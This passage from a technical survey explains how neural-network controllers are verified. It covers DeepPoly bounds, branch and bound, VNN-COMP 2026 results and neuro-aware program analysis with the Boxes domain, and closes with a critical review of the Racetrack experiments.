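| DeepPoly | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |

DeepPoly now has the worst lower bound. It uses the lower line x for ReLU(x) and 0 for ReLU(−x), which shows only that y ≥ x, and x may be −1. The interval method does better because it uses the fact that neither ReLU can be negative. An analyser can run both methods and keep the better bound at each end, since the true range must lie inside both results. It could also choose better slopes for the lower lines. If both ReLUs use the same λ, their lower bounds λx and −λx add up to 0, which is the correct lower bound.

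### Finding new rules automatically

Every other activation function needs its own transfer function and a proof that it is sound. DeepPoly's designers wrote both by hand for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to write transfer functions.

In their system, a language model proposes several rules in a small specialised programming language. A checker looks for errors in the code, and a second model call repairs them. A solver then tries to prove that each rule is sound for every abstract state, and returns a counterexample if it is not. If no rule is sound, the system estimates how far each one is from soundness and adds the closest one and its counterexample to the next prompt. The language model's mistakes do not endanger the result, because the system only accepts rules that the solver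 has proved sound.

The main test was HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. According to Gu and colleagues, nobody had published a DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for all inputs, and their system found one. GPT-5 did this without counterexamples, while the older GPT-4o needed several rounds. The solver cannot handle smooth curves such as GELU, ELU and sigmoid, so Gu and colleagues checked soundness for those by hand.

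### From output bounds to possible actions

A controller like the one in Racetrack only has to find which output is the largest, an operation known as *argmax*. If the analyser has only an interval for each output, several actions may be possible, because more than one output could be the largest.

Suppose the score for "left" lies in [0, 3], for "straight" in [2, 5] and for "right" in [4, 6]. "Left" can never win, because it scores at most 3 and "right" always scores at least 4. "Straight" may win, since it can reach 5. In general, action i stays possible if its upper bound is at least the largest lower bound among the other actions:

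uᵢ ≥ max lⱼ over all j ≠ i.

This rule is sound. If action i wins for some input, its score is at least as high as every other action's score, so its upper bound is at least as high as every other action's lower bound. Because the rule uses "at least", it also keeps actions that can at best tie for first place, so it works however the program breaks ties.

The test is simpler when the controller accepts any acceleration with a confidence above 0.25, as in one of the Racetrack variants. An acceleration stays possible if the upper bound of its confidence is above 0.25.

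Comparing separate intervals can keep actions the controller would never choose, because the scores often rise and fall together. In the DeepPoly example above, the network's two outputs are p + q + 1 and q, where p and q are the values of the two ReLUs in the second hidden layer. DeepPoly gives the outputs the intervals [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so the rule above keeps both actions. From the intervals alone, the first output minus the second could be anything from 1 − 2 = −1 to 5.5 − 0 = 5.5.

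The analyser can instead treat the difference as one more neuron and apply back-substitution to it. The q terms cancel, leaving p + 1, and DeepPoly computes its range as [1, 4]. The first output is always larger by at least 1, so the controller cannot choose the second action. The analyser can do this for every pair of actions and rule out action i if another action has a larger output on every input in the set. Racetrack has nine accelerations, which give 36 pairs.

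Even exact differences between scores do not always rule out an action that never wins. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], "right" scores x, "left" scores −x and "straight" always scores −0.1. "Straight" never has the highest score, because either "right" or "left" scores at least 0. But "straight" scores higher than "right" when x = −1 and higher than "left" when x = 1, so comparing it with either one alone does not rule it out for the whole set.

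### Splitting the problem

Splitting the input set at x = 0 solves the problem in this example. For x ≥ 0, "right" always beats "straight", and for x ≤ 0, "left" does. An action is possible on the whole set only if it is possible on at least one piece, so the analyser can now rule out "straight".

*Branch and bound* splits the problem systematically. The analyser first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each part, which are usually tighter because each part is smaller. It drops every part whose bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the others. The claim is proved when no parts remain, and refuted as soon as the analyser finds a concrete input that violates it.

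Splitting can make up for a very crude abstract domain, but it matters where the analyser splits. In the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], a split at 0 leaves one ReLU off in each half, and plain intervals then give [0, 1] for both. After a split at 0.5, they still give [0, 1.5] for the larger part, [−1, 0.5].

The analyser can split either the input ranges or the uncertain ReLUs. Splitting inputs works well if there are few of them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues used input splitting to prove that rotating an image does not change its classification. Their bounds were too loose for the full range of angles, so they divided it into smaller ranges and proved the property for each one. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each of the 14 inputs of the Racetrack network once would give 2^14 = 16,384 pieces.

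Splitting ReLUs brings back the enumeration of on-off patterns that abstract interpretation was supposed to avoid, and 20 uncertain ReLUs can lead to about a million cases. Good bounds can prove the claim for a large group of patterns at once. They also show that many ReLUs are always on or always off, so those ReLUs don't need to be split. Li and colleagues used their bounds this way to avoid case splits in Reluplex, an exact verifier.

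### What network verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their tools at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results for 13 tools. Each task consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A tool can either prove the claim or give a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network, allowing a small numerical tolerance on its outputs.

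A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one costs 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These were the top five:

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Of these, proofs | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
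| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |

The two leading tools combine linear bounds, similar to those of DeepPoly, with branch and bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, an optimisation method that improves them in small steps, instead of limiting the slope of a ReLU's lower bound to 0 or 1. It also uses the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds. Vibecheck uses a similar mix of methods. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN.

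PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the highest-ranked tool whose developers describe it as based on abstract interpretation. It uses several kinds of zonotopes and relies on branch and bound, splitting the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. It came third in both the main track and the smaller extended track. NeuralSAT found more proofs and would have overtaken PyRAT in the main track without the penalties, so PyRAT's rank there is partly due to its reliability.

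The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, and PyRAT proved 15. The claims allowed changes to as few as one pixel or as many as all 150,528.

The Racetrack network has fewer than 10,000 parameters, so it is closer in size to the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs each. The top three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, and PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 46. However, each task involves only one network call, while a controller calls its network repeatedly, so errors in the bounds can build up.

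Even a small network can be hard to verify. One benchmark concerns the stability of a neural controller for a simplified drone, with only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, but PyRAT found eight counterexamples and no proofs. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much like the hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange. Four tools solved all 100 tasks, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable at this size.

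Several benchmarks remain partly unsolved. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. On a new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, the best tool solved 38 of 60 tasks. The benchmark's designer chose many of these tasks because α,β-CROWN had taken a long time on them or failed. α,β-CROWN had run out of time on only 5% of the full set of 60,000 tasks from which the 60 were drawn.

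The results for vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, are harder to interpret. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims, while ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200. The organisers recorded no errors for ACT on this benchmark, but they would probably not have noticed a false proof. The benchmark's designers removed most tasks with known counterexamples and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

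## How do the program analysis and the network analysis work together?

A network analyser needs a set of inputs, and in a controller the surrounding program determines which inputs can occur. Christakis and colleagues therefore let a program analyser run the network analyser, an approach they call *neuro-aware program analysis*. The program analyser works through the controller one command at a time. Whenever it reaches the network call, it passes the network analyser the inputs that are possible at that point and receives the possible outputs.

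The network call is a separate command, o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), which sets the variable o to the network's output for the inputs i₁ to iₙ. In Racetrack, o is the acceleration. The program analyser already has transfer functions for all the other commands, so it needs only one more, for the network call.

### The transfer function for a network call

The simplest sound rule is to havoc the answer. Let d be the abstract state before the call:

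```
if d is empty:  return empty
return forget(d, o)
```

An empty abstract state contains no concrete states, so no run reaches this point. The operation *forget* deletes everything d records about o and keeps the rest. This rule proved too weak in the analysis of the controller alone.

The full rule starts in the same way but then consults the network analyser:

```
if d is empty:  return empty
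inputs  = project(d, i1, ..., in)
n       = convert(inputs)
n'      = analyse_network(n)
answer  = convert_back(n')
return forget(d, o) ⊓ answer
```

Suppose d describes the start of the fourth round, when three rounds are complete, the speed lies in [0, 1], and the acceleration is still 0 from the round before. *Project* does the opposite of forget, keeping only what d records about the network's inputs. Here it keeps the speed and drops the round counter and the old acceleration.

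*Convert* translates this description into the network analyser's domain. The Racetrack program stores positions, speeds and distances as integers, because most program analysers handle floating-point numbers poorly. The network takes normalised floating-point numbers, so an interface layer rescales the inputs. The network analyser, DeepSymbol or DeepPoly in the experiments, computes an interval for each output. The interface layer then turns these intervals into a set of possible accelerations.

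The last line combines two descriptions with the *meet* operator ⊓, which keeps the states that fit both. The first description, forget(d, o), still contains the round counter and the speed, and the second contains the new acceleration.

The analyser must forget the old acceleration before it takes the meet. If d still included the constraint that the acceleration is 0 and the network's output were 1, no state would satisfy both, so the meet would be empty. The analyser would then conclude that no run gets past the network call, and it would accept any claim about the rest of the program as proved, even a false one.

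### Why the rule is sound

Take any concrete state s that fits d, and let s′ be the state after the call. Christakis and colleagues assume that calling the network has no side effects, so s′ differs from s only in the value of o. The rule is sound if s′ always fits the result, which follows in five steps:

1. The inputs in s fit project(d, i₁, …, iₙ), because projecting only removes constraints.
2. They also fit n, provided that convert never loses a possible input.
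3. The network's real answer for these inputs fits n′, because the network analysis is sound.
4. It also fits the converted answer, provided that convert_back never loses a possible answer.
5. The state s′ fits forget(d, o), since it agrees with s on everything except o, and forget allows any value for o. It therefore fits both sides of the meet.

Steps 2 and 4 allow the conversions to add impossible values but not to remove possible ones. Christakis and colleagues express this by requiring that converting any abstract state x and then converting the result back gives a description that covers x.

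That condition is not enough for a proof, which requires each conversion to be sound separately. Suppose convert added 10 to every speed by mistake and convert_back subtracted 10. The round trip would return x, but the network analysis would have used the wrong speeds, and its result might leave out the real acceleration. This matters in practice because the interface layer rescales the inputs, and a round-trip test could miss a wrong scale there.

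### Two rounds of the loop

In a small example of this exchange, a vehicle starts at rest at position 0 on a straight track. In each round, the controller adds the acceleration to the speed and then adds the new speed to the position. The network computes the acceleration as max(0, 1 − speed), which raises the speed from 0 to 1 and then keeps it there. As in Racetrack, a disturbance may set the acceleration to 0 in any round, but the speed still never exceeds 1.

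With plain intervals, the analysis of the first two rounds looks like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, from program to network analysis | 0 | [0, 1] |
| Acceleration, from network to program analysis | 1 | [0, 1] |
| Acceleration after the join with the disturbance | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Speed after the move | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Position after the move | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |

In round 1, the program analysis has an exact speed, so the network analysis returns a single acceleration. The join with the disturbance then merges two paths into one abstract state. In round 2, the program analysis passes the speeds of both paths to the network analysis together, so a single run covers both. At the end of round 2, one abstract state describes all four paths.

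This also resolves the circular dependence between speed and acceleration, because the analysis doesn't need a bound on either in advance. It starts from the known initial state, lets the set of speeds grow round by round, and repeats the network analysis for each larger set. If a round adds no new states, the analysis has reached a fixpoint, and the last network analysis covers every input the network can receive.

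Without the network analysis, the acceleration could be anything from −1 to 1, and after two rounds the speed would lie in [−2, 2] and the position in [−3, 3]. The exchange between the two analyses rules out backward motion. But it still allows a speed of 2, which is impossible, and with intervals the upper bound on the speed rises by 1 in every further round. The network accelerates the vehicle only when the speed is 0, but the separate intervals [0, 1] for speed and acceleration do not capture this link. Exchanging results is therefore not enough if the descriptions exchanged are too coarse.

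### How conversion can ruin precision

Even an exact result from the network analysis can lose precision when it is converted back for the program analysis. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with moves numbered from 0 to 7. Suppose the network analysis finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If the program analysis uses intervals, convert_back has to return [1, 7], which adds five moves that the network would never select, and one of them may lead into a wall.

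How much precision an interval loses here depends on how the moves are numbered, which is arbitrary. If the same two moves were numbered 1 and 2, the interval [1, 2] would represent them exactly. Renumbering can make some pairs of moves adjacent, but not every pair.

Christakis and colleagues report that this loss prevented proofs in the Racetrack variants they analysed. They therefore chose a *disjunctive domain* for the program analysis. Such a domain can keep several separate pieces, so the answer can be "1 or 7".

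### The Boxes domain

They chose the Boxes domain, which Gurfinkel and Chaki (2010) developed in *Boxes* as a refinement of intervals. A *box* gives an interval for each variable, and an abstract state is a finite union of boxes. The join of two states is exact because the analyser can keep all the boxes from both. Gange, Navas and colleagues point out in *Disjunctive Interval Analysis* that the domain can also express conditional facts, such as "if x is at least 2, then y lies between 0 and 4".

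In the example above, Boxes can represent the state after round 1 as two pieces, one with position 0 and speed 0, the other with position 1 and speed 1. The network accelerates by 1 in the first piece and by 0 in the second. After round 2 there are three pieces:

- position 0, speed 0
- position 1, speed 1
- position 2, speed 1

These are exactly the reachable states, and two of the four paths end in the last one. The speeds are 0 and 1, as they were after round 1, so another round cannot produce a new speed. This proves that the speed never exceeds 1, although the position keeps growing.

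This works only if the network analysis relates each output to the input that produced it. If the analysis returns only "the acceleration is 0 or 1", the meet allows both accelerations in both pieces. A vehicle with speed 1 could then accelerate again and reach position 3 with speed 2. The transfer function allows a more precise result because n′ can describe the inputs together with o, as in "speed 0 and acceleration 1, or speed 1 and acceleration 0". Analysing the network separately for each piece would also provide this information, but would require more network analyses.

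Boxes cannot describe every relation between variables exactly. Gange and colleagues give the example 0 ≤ x < y. The box x ≥ 0, y ≥ 1 covers this condition but also includes x = y = 1. Treating x = 0 separately and requiring y ≥ 2 for larger x removes that state, but x = y = 2 remains. Each further split improves the description a little, but for unbounded integers the process never ends. On a finite map it would end, but it may take many boxes.

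To save memory, the analyser stores the boxes in a *decision diagram*, a branching structure with one variable at each branching point. Boxes with the same constraints on the remaining variables can share that part of the diagram. In the original version, every branching point has two exits, for example x ≤ 42 and x > 42, and a separate solver handles the arithmetic.

That solver cannot handle the multiplication of two variables. Suppose x lies in [−20, −10] and y in [−10, −5], or x lies in [5, 10] and y in [10, 20]. In both cases the product x·y lies between 50 and 200. According to Gange and colleagues, the original version first merges the two boxes into one, with x in [−20, 10] and y in [−10, 20], and gets [−400, 200] for the product. Their newer version allows a branching point to have many exits, one for each range of values, and computes the product separately along each branch, which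 gives [50, 200].

Gurfinkel and Chaki report that all their operations take time polynomial in the size of the abstract states. Gange and colleagues state that arithmetic in their version takes exponential time in the worst case, since every path through the diagram may lead to a different calculation, but they found no loss of speed in their experiments. In either version, the abstract states can become very large if the analyser never merges pieces.

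### Looking up the map

Even with Boxes, the analysis of Racetrack was not precise enough, because the controller keeps reading from arrays, such as the map, which is indexed by the x and y coordinates of a cell. Many analysers describe all the elements of an array with one abstract value to reduce computation. If a map contains both free cells and obstacles, the analysis then treats every cell as a possible obstacle and every move as a possible crash.

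An analyser can avoid this by tracking each element separately, but it still has to join several elements if the index is uncertain. The compiler, Clang, causes a further problem by turning a two-dimensional array into a one-dimensional one. On a map 12 cells wide, the cell in row 2 and column 3 gets the index 2 × 12 + 3 = 27, and the cell in row 4 and column 3 gets 51. If the vehicle may be in either cell, the smallest interval containing both indices is [27, 51]. This interval covers 25 cells, some of which may be obstacles far from the vehicle.

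Christakis and colleagues noticed that the program fills these arrays at the start and never changes them. Such an array is a fixed function from indices to values, much like a trained network. They therefore gave array reads their own command, o := ar(i₁, …, iₙ), with one index per dimension. Its transfer function has the same form as the one for network calls and differs only in the conversions and the analysis between them.

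They illustrate it with this short C program, in which the star stands for an unknown value:

```
int arr[] = {0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13};
int idx = *;
assume(0 <= idx && idx <= 6);
int elem = arr[idx];
assert(elem < 13);
```

Before the read, the interval for idx is [0, 6]. The conversion lists the concrete indices from 0 to 6. The array analysis looks up each index and collects the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Converting this set back to an interval gives [0, 8], which proves that elem is less than 13. An analyser with a single abstract value for the whole array would have obtained [0, 13] and could not have proved this bound.

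An analyser that tracks the eight elements separately would also get [0, 8] in this example by joining elements 0 to 6. The new rule has a clearer advantage when the program analysis uses Boxes. It can then return the individual values instead of an interval, and look up the possible pairs of coordinates without first turning them into a single index.

Listing concrete indices is a small-scale form of state enumeration, which the analysis otherwise avoids. It works because the index has a limited number of possible values. The largest Racetrack map has 45 × 50 = 2,250 cells, so a lookup never needs to check more than that. The rule also requires the arrays to stay constant. If the program could change an element later, the analyser would be using outdated values, and the proof would not be sound.

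Christakis and colleagues suggest using the same approach for other code with fixed lookup tables, such as fast hash functions. More generally, it suits any code that is too difficult for the ordinary program analysis, as long as someone can supply a more precise analysis for it.

### What each analyser has to provide

The program analyser performs most of the analysis, so it needs a complete abstract domain, including a way to compare abstract states and the operations join, meet, forget and project. If the domain is infinite or very large, it also needs widening and narrowing. Christakis and colleagues used Crab, which analyses LLVM bitcode, the intermediate code that Clang generates from C. They expect other analysers with a similar structure, such as Astrée, to work too.

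The network analyser only has to take a set of inputs and return a set that contains every possible output. It doesn't need a join or widening, because the program analyser handles the loop. It also doesn't have to use abstract interpretation. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, has a function that returns guaranteed bounds for a box of inputs, so it could in principle replace DeepSymbol. But the network analyser must be sound, because the analysis of every later round builds on its results, and a single missing acceleration can invalidate the proof for the whole program.

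The program analyser could also run two sound network analysers at every call and take the meet of their results. This can be more precise than running two complete analyses and comparing their final results, because an acceleration that either network analyser excludes early on does not enter the later rounds.

The same transfer function works wherever the program calls the network. In some Racetrack variants, the controller simulates the next few moves before it moves, calling the network up to a fixed number of additional times. If it predicts a crash, it reverses the planned acceleration. Each of these calls is another o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), so the analysis needs no new rule for this safeguard.

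### Other ways to connect the two sides

Most related methods start from a mathematical model of the controlled system instead of a program. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how they developed from separate tools for networks and for dynamical systems. Some compute bounds on the network's output and pass them to a reachability tool, which calculates the states a system can reach under piecewise-linear or differential equations. Others translate the network into a form that a reachability tool such as Flow* can process directly, so that the tool analyzes the network and the system together.

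Conversion is much simpler if the program analysis and the network analysis use the same kind of description. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses boxes throughout. The real controller solves an optimisation problem whenever it needs an action. Repeating this for many states would be slow, so the analysis replaces the controller with a network trained to imitate it. A network verifier bounds the network's actions, and interval rules for the system's equations then bound the states that follow. The two corners of the box evolve like a single state of a larger system, so one simulated run computes the whole sequence of boxes. At the end, the method enlarges each box by a margin that covers the difference between the network and the real controller.

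*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and combines the two analyses into one. It represents the network and the system's equations as a single *computation graph*, a chain of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds for the entire graph. To follow the system over several rounds, the analyst repeats the calculation for each round.

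This gives a more precise result for the vehicle in the earlier example. When the network chooses the acceleration, the next speed is v + max(0, 1 − v). For v in [0, 1] the ReLU is always on, so the formula becomes v + 1 − v, which is exactly 1. Intervals gave [0, 2] for the same step because the exchange between the analyses lost the connection between speed and acceleration.

The drawback is that the analyst has to express the system as a computation graph, which is finite and contains no loops. The analyst therefore has to write out each round or prove something about a single round that holds for all of them. This is natural for a system given by a few equations but much harder for a C program like Racetrack, which reads arrays and can leave the loop early. Christakis and colleagues can analyse such code as it is.

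*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) passes information only once, from the program analysis to the network analysis. The method starts with a model containing a *control envelope*, a rule that states which actions are permitted in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying this rule keeps the system safe. It uses these to derive a logical condition on the network's inputs and outputs. An off-the-shelf network verifier then checks whether the network satisfies that condition.

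This resembles the robot whose network must not output "right" next to an obstacle, except that here a proof guarantees that the condition is sufficient for safety. The network verifier checks only a single call, not the loop, so no error builds up from round to round, and the guarantee can cover an unlimited number of rounds. But a person first has to find the control envelope and prove the model safe. Neuro-aware program analysis needs no such proof in advance, because it computes the relevant set of inputs as it analyzes the loop.

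## What did the Racetrack experiments show?

Christakis and colleagues published the first test of a combined program and network analysis in 2021. For well-trained networks, the analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from most start cells. The evaluation did not measure whether the remaining cells are actually dangerous or how long a simpler method would have taken, and how good the result is depends on both.

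### The setup

The experiments used the 400-line C program and the small 14-input network described earlier, on three maps called barto-small (12 × 35 cells), barto-big (30 × 33) and ring (45 × 50). The printed maps show 233, 549 and 695 possible start cells respectively, counting every cell that is neither obstacle nor goal. Crab analysed the program with the Boxes domain. For the network it called either DeepSymbol or ERAN, a tool that contains the DeepPoly domain.

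The team trained the networks with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. They rated each network by its average reward over 100 runs from random start cells. A "good" network collected more than 70% of the highest achievable reward, a "moderate" one about 50% and a "poor" one about 30%. These ratings measure driving skill rather than safety, so a network rated good may still crash from some cells.

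Christakis and colleagues refer to 26 variants of Racetrack. Their figures show 20 different combinations of program and network, and six of these appear twice, once for each network analyser, which would make 26. The project's web page, Perspicuous Computing's *Safety Verification*, mentions 33 variants but doesn't list them. Each setting has results for only one trained network, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance in training.

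The experiments ran on a computer with 48 processor cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. The team set no limits on time or memory, and the analysis never needed more than 13.5 gigabytes.

### The baseline without a network analysis

For comparison, Christakis and colleagues used Crab to analyse the controller alone, allowing the network's output to take any value. Every start cell came out red on all three maps at three levels of disturbance. Replacing Boxes with polyhedra, the other very precise domain in Crab, did not change these results.

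With arbitrary accelerations, the car can hit a wall or leave the map within 50 rounds from any start cell, so even an exact analysis would report a possible crash everywhere. The baseline therefore confirms that a proof needs information about the network, but outperforming it is only weak evidence that the combined analysis is precise.

A comparison that switched off one improvement at a time would be more informative, but Christakis and colleagues don't report how many cells they could prove without the Boxes domain or without the special treatment of arrays.

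### How many cells the combination proved

These are the results for good networks without lookahead. "Proved" means the vehicle certainly reaches a goal within 50 rounds, and the times are averages per start cell.

| Map and disturbance | Proved with DeepSymbol | Proved with ERAN | Time with DeepSymbol | Time with ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small, zeroed acceleration | 216 (93%) | 214 (92%) | 14 min 53 s | 8 min 11 s |
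| barto-big, zeroed acceleration | 455 (83%) | 459 (84%) | 18 min 55 s | 16 min 42 s |
| ring, zeroed acceleration | 499 (72%) | 485 (70%) | 11 min 33 s | 18 min 18 s |
| barto-small, network noise | 170 (73%) | 181 (78%) | 15 min 41 s | 8 min 24 s |
| barto-big, network noise | 109 (20%) | 131 (24%) | 13 min 24 s | 14 min 10 s |
| ring, network noise | 195 (28%) | 203 (29%) | 7 min 57 s | 13 min 11 s |

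In the first three rows, the controller may set the acceleration to 0 instead of applying the network's choice. In the last three, it may apply any acceleration whose confidence exceeds 0.25.

Analysis took eight to 19 minutes per start cell. The cells are independent, so the team analysed them in parallel, but barto-big still took 3 hours and 53 minutes with DeepSymbol and zeroed acceleration. That run used roughly 170 hours of processor time for one small map and one network.

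The verdict on a red cell applies only to a vehicle that starts there, so other vehicles need not avoid the cell. Some red cells are surrounded by green ones. Christakis and colleagues point out that a vehicle that starts in a green cell may never enter the red one, or may enter it only at a safe speed and direction.

### Why the two disturbances differ so much

For the results in the table, the program sets the acceleration to zero only when the vehicle is more than three cells away from every obstacle. Christakis and colleagues also tried limits of two cells and one cell. The proof succeeded for fewer start cells each time, though the analysis took about as long. They left out a limit of zero because they expected the proof to fail for every start cell.

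The limit of three cells makes the task easier than the exponential number of paths suggests. Long stretches of the ring are only five cells wide, with walls on both sides. Even the middle lane is three cells from either wall, so the disturbance never occurs on these stretches. It also never occurs in the top third of barto-small, where the track is four to six cells wide. The disturbance creates no new paths while the vehicle is on such a stretch, so the 72% and 93% in the table come from a controller that is undisturbed for much of its drive.

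Network noise has no such exception, so it can affect the vehicle right next to a wall, where the network's second choice may lead to a crash. On barto-big, 83% of cells are proved with the first disturbance but only 20% with network noise.

Part of this gap may come from the analysis. For a single input, the controller chooses from at most three accelerations, but for a large set of inputs the analyser may have to keep more, because more than three upper bounds can exceed 0.25. Each extra acceleration adds states to the next round, which makes the set of inputs larger and the bounds looser. Real crashes and loose bounds would both turn cells red, and the maps do not show which was the cause.

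### Training quality

The analysis proved fewer cells for moderate networks than for good ones, and fewer still for poor ones. Christakis and colleagues show this on coloured maps without giving counts. *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* (Baier, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) prints two of the barto-big maps side by side to illustrate the same effect.

A badly trained network's additional red cells may reflect imprecision in the analysis as well as how unsafe the network is. The network crashes more often, so some of these cells must be correct. But it may also be harder to analyse. If its confidence values lie close together, even slightly loose bounds leave several accelerations possible, and the analyser has to follow all of them.

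The one exception to the trend was barto-big, where the analysis ruled out a crash without proving arrival (blue cells) more often for the poor network than for the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect that this is due to chance in training and to the rewards, which penalize crashing more than getting stuck. A network may therefore learn to avoid walls before it learns to find the goal.

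Analysis times for moderate and poor networks varied without a clear pattern. On barto-small, analysis averaged 27 minutes and 35 seconds for the moderate network and just under 15 minutes for the good one. Badly trained vehicles may drive in circles, so the analyser has more rounds to process.

### DeepSymbol and ERAN

With zeroed acceleration, neither network analyser is clearly better at proving that the vehicle arrives. ERAN proved arrival from four more cells on barto-big, while DeepSymbol did so from two more on barto-small and 14 more on the ring. The difference in blue cells on the ring was larger, with 71 for ERAN and six for DeepSymbol. Counting both green and blue cells, the analysis ruled out a crash from 556 cells on the ring with ERAN and 505 with DeepSymbol. Someone who cares only about collisions should therefore prefer ERAN on the ring, even though it has fewer green cells.

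With network noise, ERAN proved more cells on all three maps. This fits how the noise works, since a tighter upper bound on a confidence value can remove an acceleration altogether.

ERAN was nearly twice as fast as DeepSymbol on barto-small and clearly slower on the ring. Christakis and colleagues report that on barto-big with zeroed acceleration, the network analysis took 16% of the time with DeepSymbol (roughly three minutes) and 57% with ERAN (roughly nine and a half minutes). The analysis of the C program took the rest, about 16 minutes with DeepSymbol and seven with ERAN. ERAN's bounds take longer to compute, but they probably left fewer accelerations for the program analysis to follow. If so, spending more time on the network can reduce the total time. On the ring, the program analysis took about eight and a half minutes with either tool, so ERAN's additional time on the network did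 not shorten it.

Christakis and colleagues suggest running several network analysers in parallel. The user could take the first result or, if proofs matter more than time, wait for all the results and count a cell as proved if any analyser proves it.

### Lookahead

In the lookahead variants, the controller simulates the planned move and the next few, and reverses the acceleration if it predicts a crash. Christakis and colleagues tested this safeguard on barto-small with a moderate network, because a good network needs it less.

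| Additional network calls per move | Time per start cell | Share spent on the network | Rest, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 min 35 s | 45% | 15 min |
| 1 | 1 h 12 min 20 s | 15% | 62 min |
| 3 | 1 h 47 min 5 s | 11% | 95 min |

Almost all of the additional time went into analyzing the controller's code. The network analysis took about 11 or 12 minutes in all three settings, although the program may call the network up to four times per move in the last one. These times are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying an average time by an average share. The simulated moves also need map lookups and collision checks, and each collision check adds another branch to the program.

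With the safeguard, the analysis proved some cells that it could not prove without lookahead. But it also proved a few cells with one additional call and failed to prove them with three. Christakis and colleagues attribute these failures to lost precision in the more complex program. They may be right, but looking further ahead can also make the vehicle itself less safe.

Suppose a vehicle stands still on a straight track with a wall directly behind it and another wall 10 cells ahead, and the network always accelerates forward by 1. With three additional calls, the program simulates four moves of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cells, which end in the wall ahead. It therefore reverses the acceleration, and the vehicle immediately backs into the wall behind it. With one additional call, the program simulates only the first two moves and finds no crash, so the vehicle drives forward. It brakes as it nears the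 wall ahead, then moves back and forth in front of it without crashing or reaching the goal.

Reversing the planned acceleration also changes nothing when it is 0. So when a cell loses its proof under a longer lookahead, the loss may be a false alarm or a correct warning that the safeguard is flawed.

### How many red cells are false alarms?

With DeepSymbol and zeroed acceleration, 16 cells on barto-small, 94 on barto-big and 190 on the ring remained red. Christakis and colleagues did not determine which of these can lead to a crash. They describe the combined analysis as highly precise because it proves the vast majority of cells, but the number of proofs alone doesn't establish that. On the ring, the analysis proved every safe cell if all 190 red cells are dangerous, but missed more than a quarter of the safe cells if none are.

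Comparing the two network analysers gives a lower limit on the number of false alarms. If both analyses are sound, any cell that one marks red and the other marks crash-free is a false alarm by the first. On the ring, ERAN found 556 crash-free cells and DeepSymbol found 505, so at least 51 of DeepSymbol's 190 red cells are false alarms. The same calculation gives at least four on barto-small and eight on barto-big. Altogether, at least 63 of the 300 red cells, or 21%, are false alarms. The true number may be much higher, because both tools can mark the same safe cell red.

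### No timed comparison with enumeration

Christakis and colleagues conclude that their method handles such tasks more effectively than exhaustive enumeration. They base this on the exponential growth in the number of paths, and they report no run of any enumeration method. The argument is convincing against path enumeration when the disturbances recur in many rounds. It doesn't apply to state enumeration, which by the earlier estimate would need about a minute of network calls for all the start cells on barto-small combined. The combined analysis took 8 to 16 minutes for each cell.

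Baier and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, had already noted that exhaustive probabilistic model checking works on small instances of Racetrack. They also call the benchmark a toy example. It lacks traffic, continuous motion and limits on what the vehicle can see, and they propose adding such features step by step.

### An experiment that would answer both questions

A single experiment that enumerates states, using the same trained networks, maps and C program, could supply both the missing timings and the truth about the red cells. The search needs to record only the vehicle's position and velocity, which Gros, Hermanns and colleagues represent as four integers in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in “Deep Statistical Model Checking”*.

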